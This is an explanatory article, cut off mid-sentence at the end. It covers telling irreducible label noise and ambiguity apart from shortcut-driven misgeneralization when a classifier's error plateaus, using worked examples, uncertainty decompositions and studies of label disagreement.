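# Telling irreducible error from systematic misgeneralization when a model's error stops falling

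## What an error rate that stops falling leaves undecided

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs with a cow and photographs without one. To build one, a developer collects many example inputs, each with a label recording its class, and an algorithm adjusts the program (the "model") until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. These examples are the training data. The developer keeps back other labelled examples, the test set, to measure how the model does on inputs it was not trained on. The error rate is the share of test examples for which the model's output differs from the recorded label.

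The developer wants to know the model's average error over all the inputs it will receive in use. The test set gives an estimate, but Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) explain in *Model validation in machine learning* that this estimate is meaningful only if the test items reasonably represent those inputs. Usually the developer splits one collection of examples at random into training data and a test set. The test items are then in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data. Photographs from another country or camera would be out-of-distribution.

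As training data, model size or training time grows, error usually falls and then flattens into a plateau. The remaining mistakes may be ones no model could avoid, because some labels are faulty or some inputs do not settle the answer. Or the model may have learned a wrong rule that works on most inputs like the training data but will fail badly elsewhere. This question comes up often. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the five best scores on each of 60 standard tests for language models. It rated saturation high or very high on 29 of them because the leading scores were so close together relative to the measurement noise. The paper's index measures only how tightly the scores bunch, so it cannot identify the source of the remaining errors.

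### Three worlds with the same test error

Suppose a model sorts photographs by whether they show a cow, and its error on 10,000 test photographs has stopped falling at 12%.

In world A, every photograph shows enough to determine the correct label, and the model has learned the right rule. But a clerk mistakenly flipped 12% of the labels at random in both the training and test sets.

In world B the clerk made no slips, but 24% of the photographs are so dark that, given the picture, a cow is as likely to be present as absent. The model is right on all the clear photographs and, by chance, on half of the dark ones.

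In world C every label is correct and every photograph is clear, but the model has learned to detect grass instead of cows. Grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses cows on grassland as one of its examples. In 88% of the photographs, grass and a cow are either both present or both absent. The other 12%, cows on beaches and meadows without cows, form a subgroup that the model always gets wrong. The training data also include such photographs, correctly labelled, so the model was trained on evidence against its rule. A model too simple to represent the shape of a cow will still rely on grass, and a more flexible one may do so if training favours the easier feature.

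Each world produces about 1,200 test errors. In all three, a randomly drawn test item has a 12% chance of counting as an error, independently of the other items. The number of errors therefore follows the same binomial distribution in all three worlds, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.12 \times 0.88} \approx 32$. A test set of a million items would estimate the 12% error rate more precisely but would not help tell the worlds apart.

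Suppose the subgroup of beach cows and empty meadows grows from 12% of the data to half. In world A, measured error stays at 12% because the clerk's slips are equally common in every kind of photograph. In world B it also stays at 12%, provided dark photographs are as common inside the subgroup as outside it. In world C the error rate equals the subgroup's share of the data, so it rises to 50%, the rate expected from random guessing.

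### The lowest error any classifier could reach

World C differs from the other two in its Bayes error: the lowest error any classifier could reach, given these inputs and this way of producing labels. *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments* (2011) builds the quantity up from a single input. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that input $x$ carries label $c$. The best possible answer is the most probable class, and that answer is wrong with probability $1 - \max_c p(c \mid x)$. The Bayes error is the average of this over all inputs:

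$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,1 - \max_c p(c \mid x)\,\right]$$

With two classes, the irreducible error is the mean, over inputs, of the smaller of the two class probabilities, so it can never exceed one half. *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses this form.

In world A, the more probable label has probability 0.88 at every input, so the Bayes error is 0.12. In world B, the Bayes error is zero on the clear photographs and 0.5 on the dark ones, which gives 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12 overall. In world C, the input determines the label, so the Bayes error is zero. Reducible error, the part of a model's error above the Bayes error, is therefore zero in worlds A and B and the full 12 percentage points in world C.

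Bayes error depends on how the labels were produced. The model in world A is never wrong about cows. Its 12% error rate measures disagreement with the clerk's records, and a Bayes error computed from those records includes the clerk's mistakes.

Comparing training error with test error, the usual first check, does not show whether the remaining error is irreducible. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) describes a speech recogniser with 15% error on its training data and 30% on held-out recordings. If 14% of the clips are unintelligible even to people, then 14 of the 15 training points are unavoidable and the main problem is the gap between 15% and 30%. If the lowest possible error is near zero, all 15 points are open to improvement. Both readings fit the same two measurements, so the lowest possible error has to be estimated separately. The check has the same limitation in the three worlds,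 because training error is 12% in each as long as the model has not memorised individual training items.

### Splitting the loss into parts

Statisticians have a standard way of dividing up a model's error. Code the label $Y$ as 1 for cow and 0 for no cow, and let $\hat f_D(x)$ be the probability of a cow that a model outputs after training on a dataset $D$. Let $f_\star(x)$ be the true probability. Averaged over the random label and over all the training sets the developer might have drawn, the squared error at an input $x$ is

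$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \hat f_D(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_D[\hat f_D(x)] - f_\star(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\hat f_D(x)\big)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Noise is the spread of the label around its true mean, and no model affects it. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of models trained on many different datasets. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to the next. If every training run learns the same wrong rule, the resulting error is all bias. If some runs learned to recognize the cow and others the grass, part of that error would appear as variance instead.

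Baygin and colleagues caution that this sum applies to squared error and that classification has no universal three-part equivalent. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) gives one version for predictions scored as right or wrong. Noise is the error rate of the best possible answer at an input. Bias is 1 if the majority vote of the retrained models differs from that best answer and 0 otherwise. Variance is how often a single retrained model disagrees with the majority. The error is a weighted sum of these terms, and the weights can be negative. Where the majority is wrong, a model that disagrees with it is right, so variance lowers the error there. Noise can lower it too. If the clerk from world A flipped 12% of the labels in the world C subgroup, the grass model's measured error on that subgroup would drop from 100% to 88%, because some of its wrong answers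 would now match wrong labels.

Most modern classifiers train on a different quantity, cross-entropy: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. Write $q(c \mid x)$ for the model's probabilities. Adding and subtracting $\sum_c p \log p$ splits the cross-entropy in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\sum_c p(c \mid x)\log q(c \mid x)\Big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x))\big]}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x))\big]}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

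The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_c p \log p$ measures the uncertainty in the true label distribution $p$ and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_c p \log (p/q)$, measures how far the model's probabilities $q$ are from $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets the losses of large generative models as the entropy of the data plus a KL divergence that larger models reduce.

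These finer measures, like the error rate, can fail to separate the three worlds. If a model in each world attaches 88% confidence to every answer and gives the same answers each time the developer retrains it, its variance is zero, its squared error is 0.106 and its cross-entropy is 0.367 (with natural logarithms) in all three.

| World | Error rate | Bayes error | Squared error = noise + bias² | Cross-entropy = entropy + KL |
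|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flipped labels | 12% | 12% | 0.106 = 0.106 + 0 | 0.367 = 0.367 + 0 |
| B, coin flips | 12% | 12% | 0.106 = 0.060 + 0.046 | 0.367 = 0.166 + 0.201 |
| C, shortcut | 12% | 0% | 0.106 = 0 + 0.106 | 0.367 = 0 + 0.367 |

The developer sees only the totals. Splitting them into their parts requires $p(c \mid x)$, which nobody has for ordinary data. In World B, the model could still lower its loss by learning to predict 50% on dark photographs, but its error rate would not change, because its guesses on those photographs would be wrong just as often at any level of confidence.

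In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated reducible from irreducible error by using generated images. They trained one image generator per class, of a type that lets the probability of each image be calculated exactly, and from these probabilities they computed $p(c \mid x)$ for every generated picture. For pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals, the Bayes error was 0.23%. The best of five classifiers trained on 50,000 such pictures had an error of 1.97% and the worst 3.02%, so nearly nine tenths of even the best one's mistakes were reducible. That figure applies to real photographs only to the extent that they resemble the generated pictures.

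Another approach is to assume there is no irreducible noise, but that assumption can determine the conclusion. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked advanced language models each question at least 30 times in most of their experiments and split the errors into bias and variance across the repeated answers. They interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, the failure that worries many AI safety researchers most, and variance as inconsistency. For the cross-entropy version of the split, they set irreducible noise to zero. This is reasonable if the answer key is correct. But if a question is mislabelled, a model that reliably answers it correctly counts as biased, so the 1,200 errors of world A would be counted as bias, like those of world C.

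### What each diagnosis would lead a developer to do

Error may also stop falling because the model hasn't finished learning. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small models whose loss stayed flat for a long stretch and then dropped suddenly. The remedy in that case is to train longer.

In world A the developer should leave the model as it is and spend the money on correcting labels. Correcting the test set would reduce measured error from 12% to zero without any change to the model, while a larger model could learn nothing more except the clerk's mistakes. According to Ng, the case for correcting test labels depends on how much of the total error they cause. If mislabelled items account for 0.6 points of a 10% error, correcting them can wait. Once total error is down to 2%, the same 0.6 points are 30% of all mistakes and distort any comparison between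 models.

New labels would not help in world B, because a second labeller looking at a dark photograph would also have to guess. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring additional variables when noise is the problem, which here might mean taking a second photograph with a flash. This will not resolve every ambiguity. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates uncertainty that more context could remove, such as uncertainty about a missing fact, from uncertainty in tasks like creative writing, where the right output depends on taste. If no better input is available, the developer can let the model decline to answer on dark photographs, or accept the 12%.

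World C calls for work on the model and its data. Mistaking it for world A is the serious error, because the developer stops with a classifier that will be wrong half the time once the mix of photographs changes. Ng suggests a larger model or different input features for avoidable bias, and warns that more training data usually has no significant effect. That warning fits data of the same mix, in which grass would still predict cows 88% of the time. In a batch made up mostly of beach cows and empty meadows, grass would be a poor predictor, so a model trained on it would be less likely to rely on grass. An extreme case in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows how much the choice of data can matter. No amount of further data from the training source reduces the uncertainty in that case, but a single observation from outside the source removes it completely.

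## Irreducible relative to which inputs and which data

A developer whose cow classifier has stalled at 12% error might argue like this:

1. More training data of the same kind no longer lowers the error.
2. Anything that more data of the same kind cannot lower is noise.
3. So the remaining error is noise.

A flat learning curve supports the claim about the data, at least over the range of sizes the developer has tried. Most of the argument rests on the claim that only noise remains as data is added, which standard definitions seem to support. Researchers divide a model's uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from randomness in the outcome, and an epistemic part, which comes from not knowing the right rule. Many define the two parts by whether more data can reduce them. Young quotes a much-cited 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, in which epistemic uncertainty is "uncertainty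 which can be explained away given enough data". Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman organised their 2021 survey of the field around the same criterion, although, as Young notes, they first asked what "reducible" means. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) still describes aleatoric uncertainty as the kind that more training observations cannot reduce. Dividing uncertainty this way makes the developer's middle premise true by definition.

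### A hidden bit that ordinary data never reveal

Young's counterexample has a single input, $X$, which is either 0 or 1. Before anyone collects data, a fair coin flip fixes a hidden bit $J$. At $X=0$, every label is a fresh coin flip, independent of $J$. At $X=1$, every label equals $J$. All the training data come from $X=0$, and the task is to predict a label at $X=1$.

A million training points are a million coin flips, and they would look the same whatever the value of $J$. The best prediction at $X=1$ therefore stays at 50% however much of this data the developer collects. But $J$ determines the label at $X=1$, so anyone who knew $J$ would predict it perfectly, and one labelled example there reveals $J$.

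The usual way to measure the two kinds of uncertainty splits the entropy of the unknown label $Y_\star$, given the training data $D_n$:

$$\underbrace{H(Y_\star \mid D_n)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(Y_\star \mid J, D_n)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew $J$. The epistemic term, a mutual information, is the average amount by which learning $J$ would reduce the uncertainty about the label. In the construction, the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term is $\log 2$, or one bit, at every sample size. All the uncertainty is therefore epistemic by this measure, but none of it is by the definition based on whether more data would reduce it. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the field's measure and its definition.

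The example still holds if the labels are noisy and a little data comes from $X=1$. Suppose labels at $X=1$ match $J$ only 90% of the time. The uncertainty at $X=1$ then has an aleatoric part of 0.325 nats (entropy in natural logarithms) and an epistemic part of 0.368 nats. Data from $X=0$ do not reduce the epistemic part, but ten labels from $X=1$ bring it below 0.0061 nats. Now let one training item in 100,000 come from $X=1$. More data of the same kind will eventually remove the epistemic uncertainty, but Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of it remains after 78,000 items, and a developer could easily stop before that point.

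Ordinary data can increase the epistemic term. In another of Young's examples, two hypotheses about a curve agree exactly between −3 and 3, where all the training points lie, but differ in how widely the curve swings outside that range. At the point 4, the average epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of training points grew from 2 to 32. The extra points made each hypothesis's prediction at 4 more precise but did not help decide between the hypotheses, so the predictions overlapped less.

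Young's construction weakens the developer's argument about the measured 12% less than it may seem. In the construction, a test set from the training source would contain only items at $X=0$. The error on it would be 50%, all of it noise, and the uncertainty at $X=1$ would not affect the test score. The construction therefore refutes the general premise, but through inputs that the test set lacks.

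The premise also fails for measured error, because of limits in the learner. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) separates several sources of epistemic uncertainty. One is the gap between the true label probabilities and the best model in the family that the developer is training. That gap remains even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and closing it takes a larger family or different built-in preferences. Another is a change of domain between training and use, which more data from the original domain does not fix. In both cases, more of the same data stops helping for reasons other than noise.

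### Where the three worlds fall

Young divides uncertainty into three parts instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data from the training source would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from other sources would remove.

In World A, where a clerk flipped 12% of the labels at random, the uncertainty is aleatoric. Someone who could see every cow and knew the clerk's exact error rate still could not predict which labels were wrong. World B is also aleatoric, because even a perfect observer could not be sure what a dark photograph shows.

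World C is harder to classify. Its training set contains counterexamples to the grass rule, so an ideal learner with enough photographs would find the right one. By that standard, world C belongs with the uncertainty that ordinary data remove. The grass model is still wrong because it fails to use the evidence in its training set. Young's split classifies only what cannot be determined from the data, so this failure falls under the gap described by Haußmann and colleagues instead.

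A small change turns world C into Young's construction. If every training photograph with a cow also had grass, and every photograph without a cow had no grass, "cow" and "grass" would fit the training data equally well. The hidden bit would be which of the two rules is right, and a single photograph of a cow on a beach would reveal it. A model that learned "grass" would make no errors on test photographs from the same source.

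If the clerk then flipped 12% of the labels at random, the grass model's test error would be 12%, all of it noise. The developer's conclusion would be correct, but the model would still miss every cow on a beach. Showing that the measured errors are noise therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the right rule.

### Why agreement between retrained models proves little

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. Heiss and colleagues compare the networks to doctors. If every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, the case itself is unclear, which corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. If the doctors give confident diagnoses that contradict each other, the uncertainty is epistemic. On this reading, a developer whose retrained models all give low-confidence predictions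 for the same photographs would attribute the errors to noise.

Young tested the method on the noisy version of the hidden-bit problem, where the epistemic term is 0.368 nats throughout. Disagreement within ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training, although the networks had not learned $J$. With $J$ unknown, the prediction with the lowest average cross-entropy at $X=1$ is 50%, and every well-trained network converges on it. In an ensemble that represented the real uncertainty, about half the members would predict 10% and half would predict 90%.

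That result is for networks trained across many simulated versions of a problem, with the hidden bit redrawn each time. Developers more often train an ensemble once, on a single dataset. Young analysed this case for a linear model with more adjustable weights than training examples. Doubling the size of the random starting weights quadruples the variance among the ensemble's predictions at an input where the data do not determine the prediction, even though the problem is the same. Disagreement can therefore overstate the epistemic term as well as understate it. Young's result is exact only for the linear model, and practical networks probably fall somewhere between the two cases.

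Heiss and colleagues accept that ensemble disagreement depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size, which developers usually choose for other reasons. They correct for this with two constants tuned on held-out data. One adjusts each network's confidence, and the other scales the spread between networks. On text-classification tasks, this lowered cross-entropy by up to 15% compared with earlier methods of adjustment. The correction would not help with the hidden bit, because held-out data from the training source contain no examples with $X=1$, and scaling a spread of zero leaves it at zero.

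### Better inputs lower the Bayes error

So far the inputs have stayed fixed. If the developer measures something else about each item, the Bayes error itself can change. Call the additional measurement $z$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[1 - \max_c p(c \mid x, z)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \max_c p(c \mid x)\right]$$

The inequality holds because $p(c \mid x)$ is the average of $p(c \mid x, z)$ over the possible values of $z$, and the maximum of an average is never larger than the average of the maxima. A classifier can always ignore $z$, so adding $z$ never raises the Bayes error, and it lowers the error if $z$ sometimes changes which answer is best.

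Suppose the developer in world B adds a heat sensor that correctly detects whether a cow is present in 90% of the dark scenes. The Bayes error on those scenes drops from 50% to 10%, and the overall Bayes error drops from 12% to 2.4%. Heiss and colleagues give the example of using a house's price and floor area to predict whether it will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, and adding the location explains much of the difference.

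Replacing an input with a summary of it, such as a smaller image or a score, can raise the Bayes error but cannot lower it. So errors that are unavoidable given only the summary may be avoidable given the original.

Research on knee pain provides a real example. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from decades-old studies of white British populations. In a sample of 4,172 people in the United States who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, Black patients reported worse pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 16.2. Adjusting for the X-ray grade reduced the gap only to 9.7 points. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern, which seemed to point to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

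Researchers then trained a neural network to predict the reported pain in each knee directly from the X-ray. They used 25,049 images from 2,877 of the patients and tested the network on 11,320 images from the other 1,295. Adjusting for the network's prediction reduced the racial gap to 6.1 points. The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the gap (95% confidence interval 3–16%), while the network's prediction accounted for 43% (33–56%). Both came from the same kind of X-ray, so some of the pain that had seemed to have no visible cause in the knee did have visible signs, which the grade leaves out.

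The network's predictions still tracked pain after the researchers controlled for race and socioeconomic status, and within each group they tracked it better than the grade did. This makes it less likely that the network was only recognising a patient's race or income from the image and predicting pain from that. The choice of training patients also mattered. A network trained on no Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse samples averaged 4.9 times.

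The network's predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The 84% that the network left unexplained may come from stress, from details of the X-ray that a better network would pick up, or from chance in how people answer a questionnaire. These results cannot separate those possibilities, and the researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network was using.

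### When 160 teams could not do better

The Fragile Families Challenge had the opposite result. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They invited researchers to predict six outcomes for children and their households when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The data came from a long-running study of families with a child born in a large US city around 2000. Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, along with the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. The organisers kept the remaining outcomes for scoring.

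The score was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y_{\text{train}})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome for a family, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y_{\text{train}}$ is the average in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. Of the 160 teams that made valid submissions, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Those scores were only a little better than a regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

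The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. The error depended heavily on which family a team was predicting and little on its method. But all the teams learned from the same families and the same variables, so they could all have missed the same pattern. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of irreducible error than it looks, for the same reason that agreement within an ensemble is.

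The knee study needed only one network that beat the grade to show that some of the leftover variation in pain was reducible. The failure of 160 teams in the Challenge cannot show that the error they left was irreducible, since another method might succeed. The unexplained knee pain would also have looked irreducible before anyone trained the network.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed. They concentrated on grades, for which the best $R^2$ was 0.19, and chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. The interviewer did not know the predicted or actual grades in advance. They split squared error into irreducible error, which is noise, and learning error, which is bias and variance taken together.

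Here the noise is the spread of outcomes among children whose recorded variables are all identical.

Some of the unexpected grades resulted from events after age 9. One boy, Charles, attended an online school and usually worked upstairs under his parents' supervision. In the term whose grades were being predicted, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grade average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the model had predicted 3.15. No survey at age 9 could have recorded this change. Other causes existed by age 9 but were not recorded in the survey. Lola had a neighbour and grandparents who kept her in school while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Her average was 3.75, and the model had predicted 3.04. In a third case, the survey included the right question, but the answer options were too coarse. Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not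 very close", the lowest of four options, when the two were physically fighting. Her average was 1.25, and the model had predicted 2.71.

These stories make large irreducible error plausible but do not measure it. The families were explaining the past, and nobody can check whether Charles would have earned good grades upstairs. The interviews also did not identify a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

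Learning error was probably large as well, because even a model restricted to 1,000 variables and their pairwise combinations would have 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 training families. An $R^2$ of 0.19 therefore does not mean that the other 81% of the variation in grades is irreducible.

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains that "more data" affects learning error and irreducible error differently. Data on more families would reduce learning error and leave irreducible error unchanged. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error, but could increase learning error because the model would have more to learn from the same number of cases. A developer who adds inputs and sees no improvement may therefore have lowered the Bayes error, even though the model can't yet benefit from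 it.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended the Challenge to 484 outcomes at age 15, using the same study and training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression on one variable was 0.01. They used standard methods and left open whether newer ones, such as models pretrained on many kinds of tables, would do better.

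Their exceptions show how much a single input can matter. A child's sex alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.33 for measured height at 15. Adding the child's height percentile at age 9 raised it to 0.62, matching the best complex model. Cantrell and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Sivak and colleagues, in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large government register, mainly because the survey included a question about whether people intended to have children.

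### Saying what the error is irreducible relative to

The word "irreducible" can be kept even if the Bayes error changes with the inputs and the effect of more data depends on where the data come from. Engineers who assess the safety of structures have kept it by tying it to the modeller's choice. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (its term for aleatoric) if the modeller foresees none. An uncertainty can therefore change category when someone finds a new way to measure it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider the division useful in practice.

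Young considers a similar defence, that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. This removes the contradiction but requires naming the data, a step Young complains that common practice skips. For example, some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more examples from the usual source, which would waste the whole budget in the hidden-bit problem.

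The defence seems right to me as a matter of definition and insufficient as a description of practice.

 We can keep the word, then, provided that each use names the inputs, the source of the labels and the source of the data.

In world A, 12% is the lowest possible error given the clerk's records, and a more careful clerk would change it. In world B, it is the lowest possible error given one photograph taken without a flash. In the Challenge, the effect of Charles's move to the basement was irreducible given a survey that ended at age 9, but a survey at 14 might have detected it. Haußmann and colleagues point out that some randomness does not depend on any such choice of inputs or data. In standard quantum mechanics, for example, no additional information would predict when a radioactive atom will decay. A die roll, however, is random only to someone who does not track the die's motion closely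 enough, and the errors from dark photographs and careless clerks likewise depend on what information is collected.

Even with all of this stated, the developer has to estimate the size of the irreducible part. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (2026), Li, Valdebenito and colleagues use the wind load on a building as an example. The wind is random, but engineers estimate how random it is from historical records, and longer records improve the estimate. A developer who estimates the noise in a set of labels at 12% is also working from limited data and may be wrong.

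## Random label errors, ambiguity and biased labels

A developer who estimates label noise at 12% still has to find out what causes it. In world A, a clerk makes random mistakes, and in world B, some photographs are too dark to label with certainty. In a further world, D, the clerk believes that bison are cows and labels them all "cow" in both the training data and the test set. Bison appear in 12% of the photographs, and the clerk makes no other mistakes.

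Let $Y$ be the correct label of an input and $\tilde Y$ the recorded one. In a random label error, $\tilde Y$ differs from $Y$ by chance, so labelling the same input again would probably give the correct label. An input is ambiguous when it doesn't contain enough information to determine $Y$, or when more than one label is defensible and there is no single $Y$. Biased labels are wrong in the same direction on a recognisable kind of input, so labelling the input again usually repeats the mistake.

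### Random errors

Noise models describe the flip rate, the probability that $\tilde Y$ differs from $Y$. Uniform noise has one flip rate, $\rho$, for every input. Class-dependent noise has a rate $\rho_Y$ for each class, so cows can have one rate and everything else another. Input-dependent noise has a rate $\rho_Y(x)$ that can also vary from photograph to photograph. *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives medical examples. A rapid test with a fixed failure rate produces uniform noise, while the rate of wrong diagnoses from chest X-rays may depend on the disease.

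With two classes, measured error follows from the flip rate and the model's true error $e$. A test item counts as an error when either the model or the label is wrong, but not both, because two wrong answers match. If the flips are independent of the model's mistakes, the measured error is

$$m = e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,e$$

In World A, $e = 0$ and $\rho = 0.12$. A model with a true error of 5% also has a measured error of 12% if the flip rate is 7.8%. A developer who knows $\rho$ from another source can solve for the true error, $e = (m-\rho)/(1-2\rho)$. At a flip rate of 50%, every model has a measured error of 50%, and the labels carry no information.

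Uniform noise raises the measured error but leaves the best answer unchanged. If a photograph shows a cow with probability $p$, the clerk records "cow" with probability $\tilde p = (1-\rho)p + \rho(1-p)$, which rearranges to

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\rho)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

When $\rho$ is below one half, $\tilde p$ and $p$ lie on the same side of one half, so a flexible model with enough data can learn the right rule from partly wrong labels. The limit is higher with more than two classes. Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, put it at $(c-1)/c$ for $c$ classes, or 90% for ten, because the wrong labels are spread over nine alternatives and none becomes more common than the right one.

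Labelling errors that follow a pattern do more damage. If the clerk records every mislabelled cow as a horse, "horse" becomes the most common label for cows once more than 50% of them are mislabelled, regardless of the number of classes. In the two-class task, suppose the clerk misses 30% of cows but never labels anything else as a cow. Then $\tilde p = 0.7p$, and "cow" is the more likely label only when $p$ exceeds about 71%. A model trained on these labels still learns the right answer for clear photographs, but it learns to answer "no cow" for a photograph that is 60% likely to show a cow.

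Label noise that depends on the input can do harm even at a low overall rate. Oyen and colleagues found that it does the most harm when the wrong labels create a false class boundary far from the true one. An overall rate of 5% could mean that every label has a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever the input, or that the labels are biased and always wrong for a particular 5% of inputs.

### When people disagree for good reasons

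Much of the evidence on ambiguity comes from natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Developers long treated the majority vote as the correct label and dissent as noise.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested that assumption. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people per pair to mark on a sliding bar how likely the hypothesis was. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. If dissent were only noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve around the true answer. For each pair, they fitted both a single curve and a mixture of curves to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten held-out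 ratings. Most pairs showed one consensus, but for 20% of all pairs a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves generally helped to predict the held-out ratings. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether raters disagreed because they lacked context and filled it in differently. They built a second set of pairs, which they call an exploratory experiment, and showed raters single words, whole sentences or a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56, though some of the rise could be because longer texts are more tiring to judge. This result is consistent with the rule that an additional measurement never raises the Bayes error, because that rule holds the labels fixed and gives more information to the classifier, whereas here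 the annotators got the information and it changed the labels they gave.

Five annotators are too few to tell whether a split vote reflects real ambiguity or random error. For the ChaosNLI dataset, described in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI. The five original annotators had split three to two on every one of these items. To keep out careless workers, the researchers mixed in items with a known answer and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them. The new majority label differed from the original on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

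A three-to-two vote can result from chance in who labeled the item or from ambiguity in the item itself. In one item with such a vote, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original majority chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral, so the old label seems to be due to an unlucky draw of five people. In another, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split 50 to 50 on that item, so it is ambiguous.

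Models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were right on about 90% of the items with the most agreement and about 50% of those with the least. Most of the errors the models shared were on low-agreement items. This is consistent with a plateau caused by ambiguity but does not prove one, since a crude rule may also fail on the sentences people disagree about.

Even 100 labels per item do not show whether the minority has a reason for its answer. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 of the ChaosNLI items and wrote a sentence to explain each label, which gave 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without being told who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

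The annotators rejected 11% of their own explanations. Removing those raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a standard index where 1 is perfect. When the researchers instead kept only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, agreement rose to 0.69. Some of that second increase is automatic, because peer votes remove unpopular answers whether or not they are mistaken. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after the annotators reviewed their own explanations, so much of the disagreement remained.

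Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data with a model from survey research. It splits an annotator's error into three terms:

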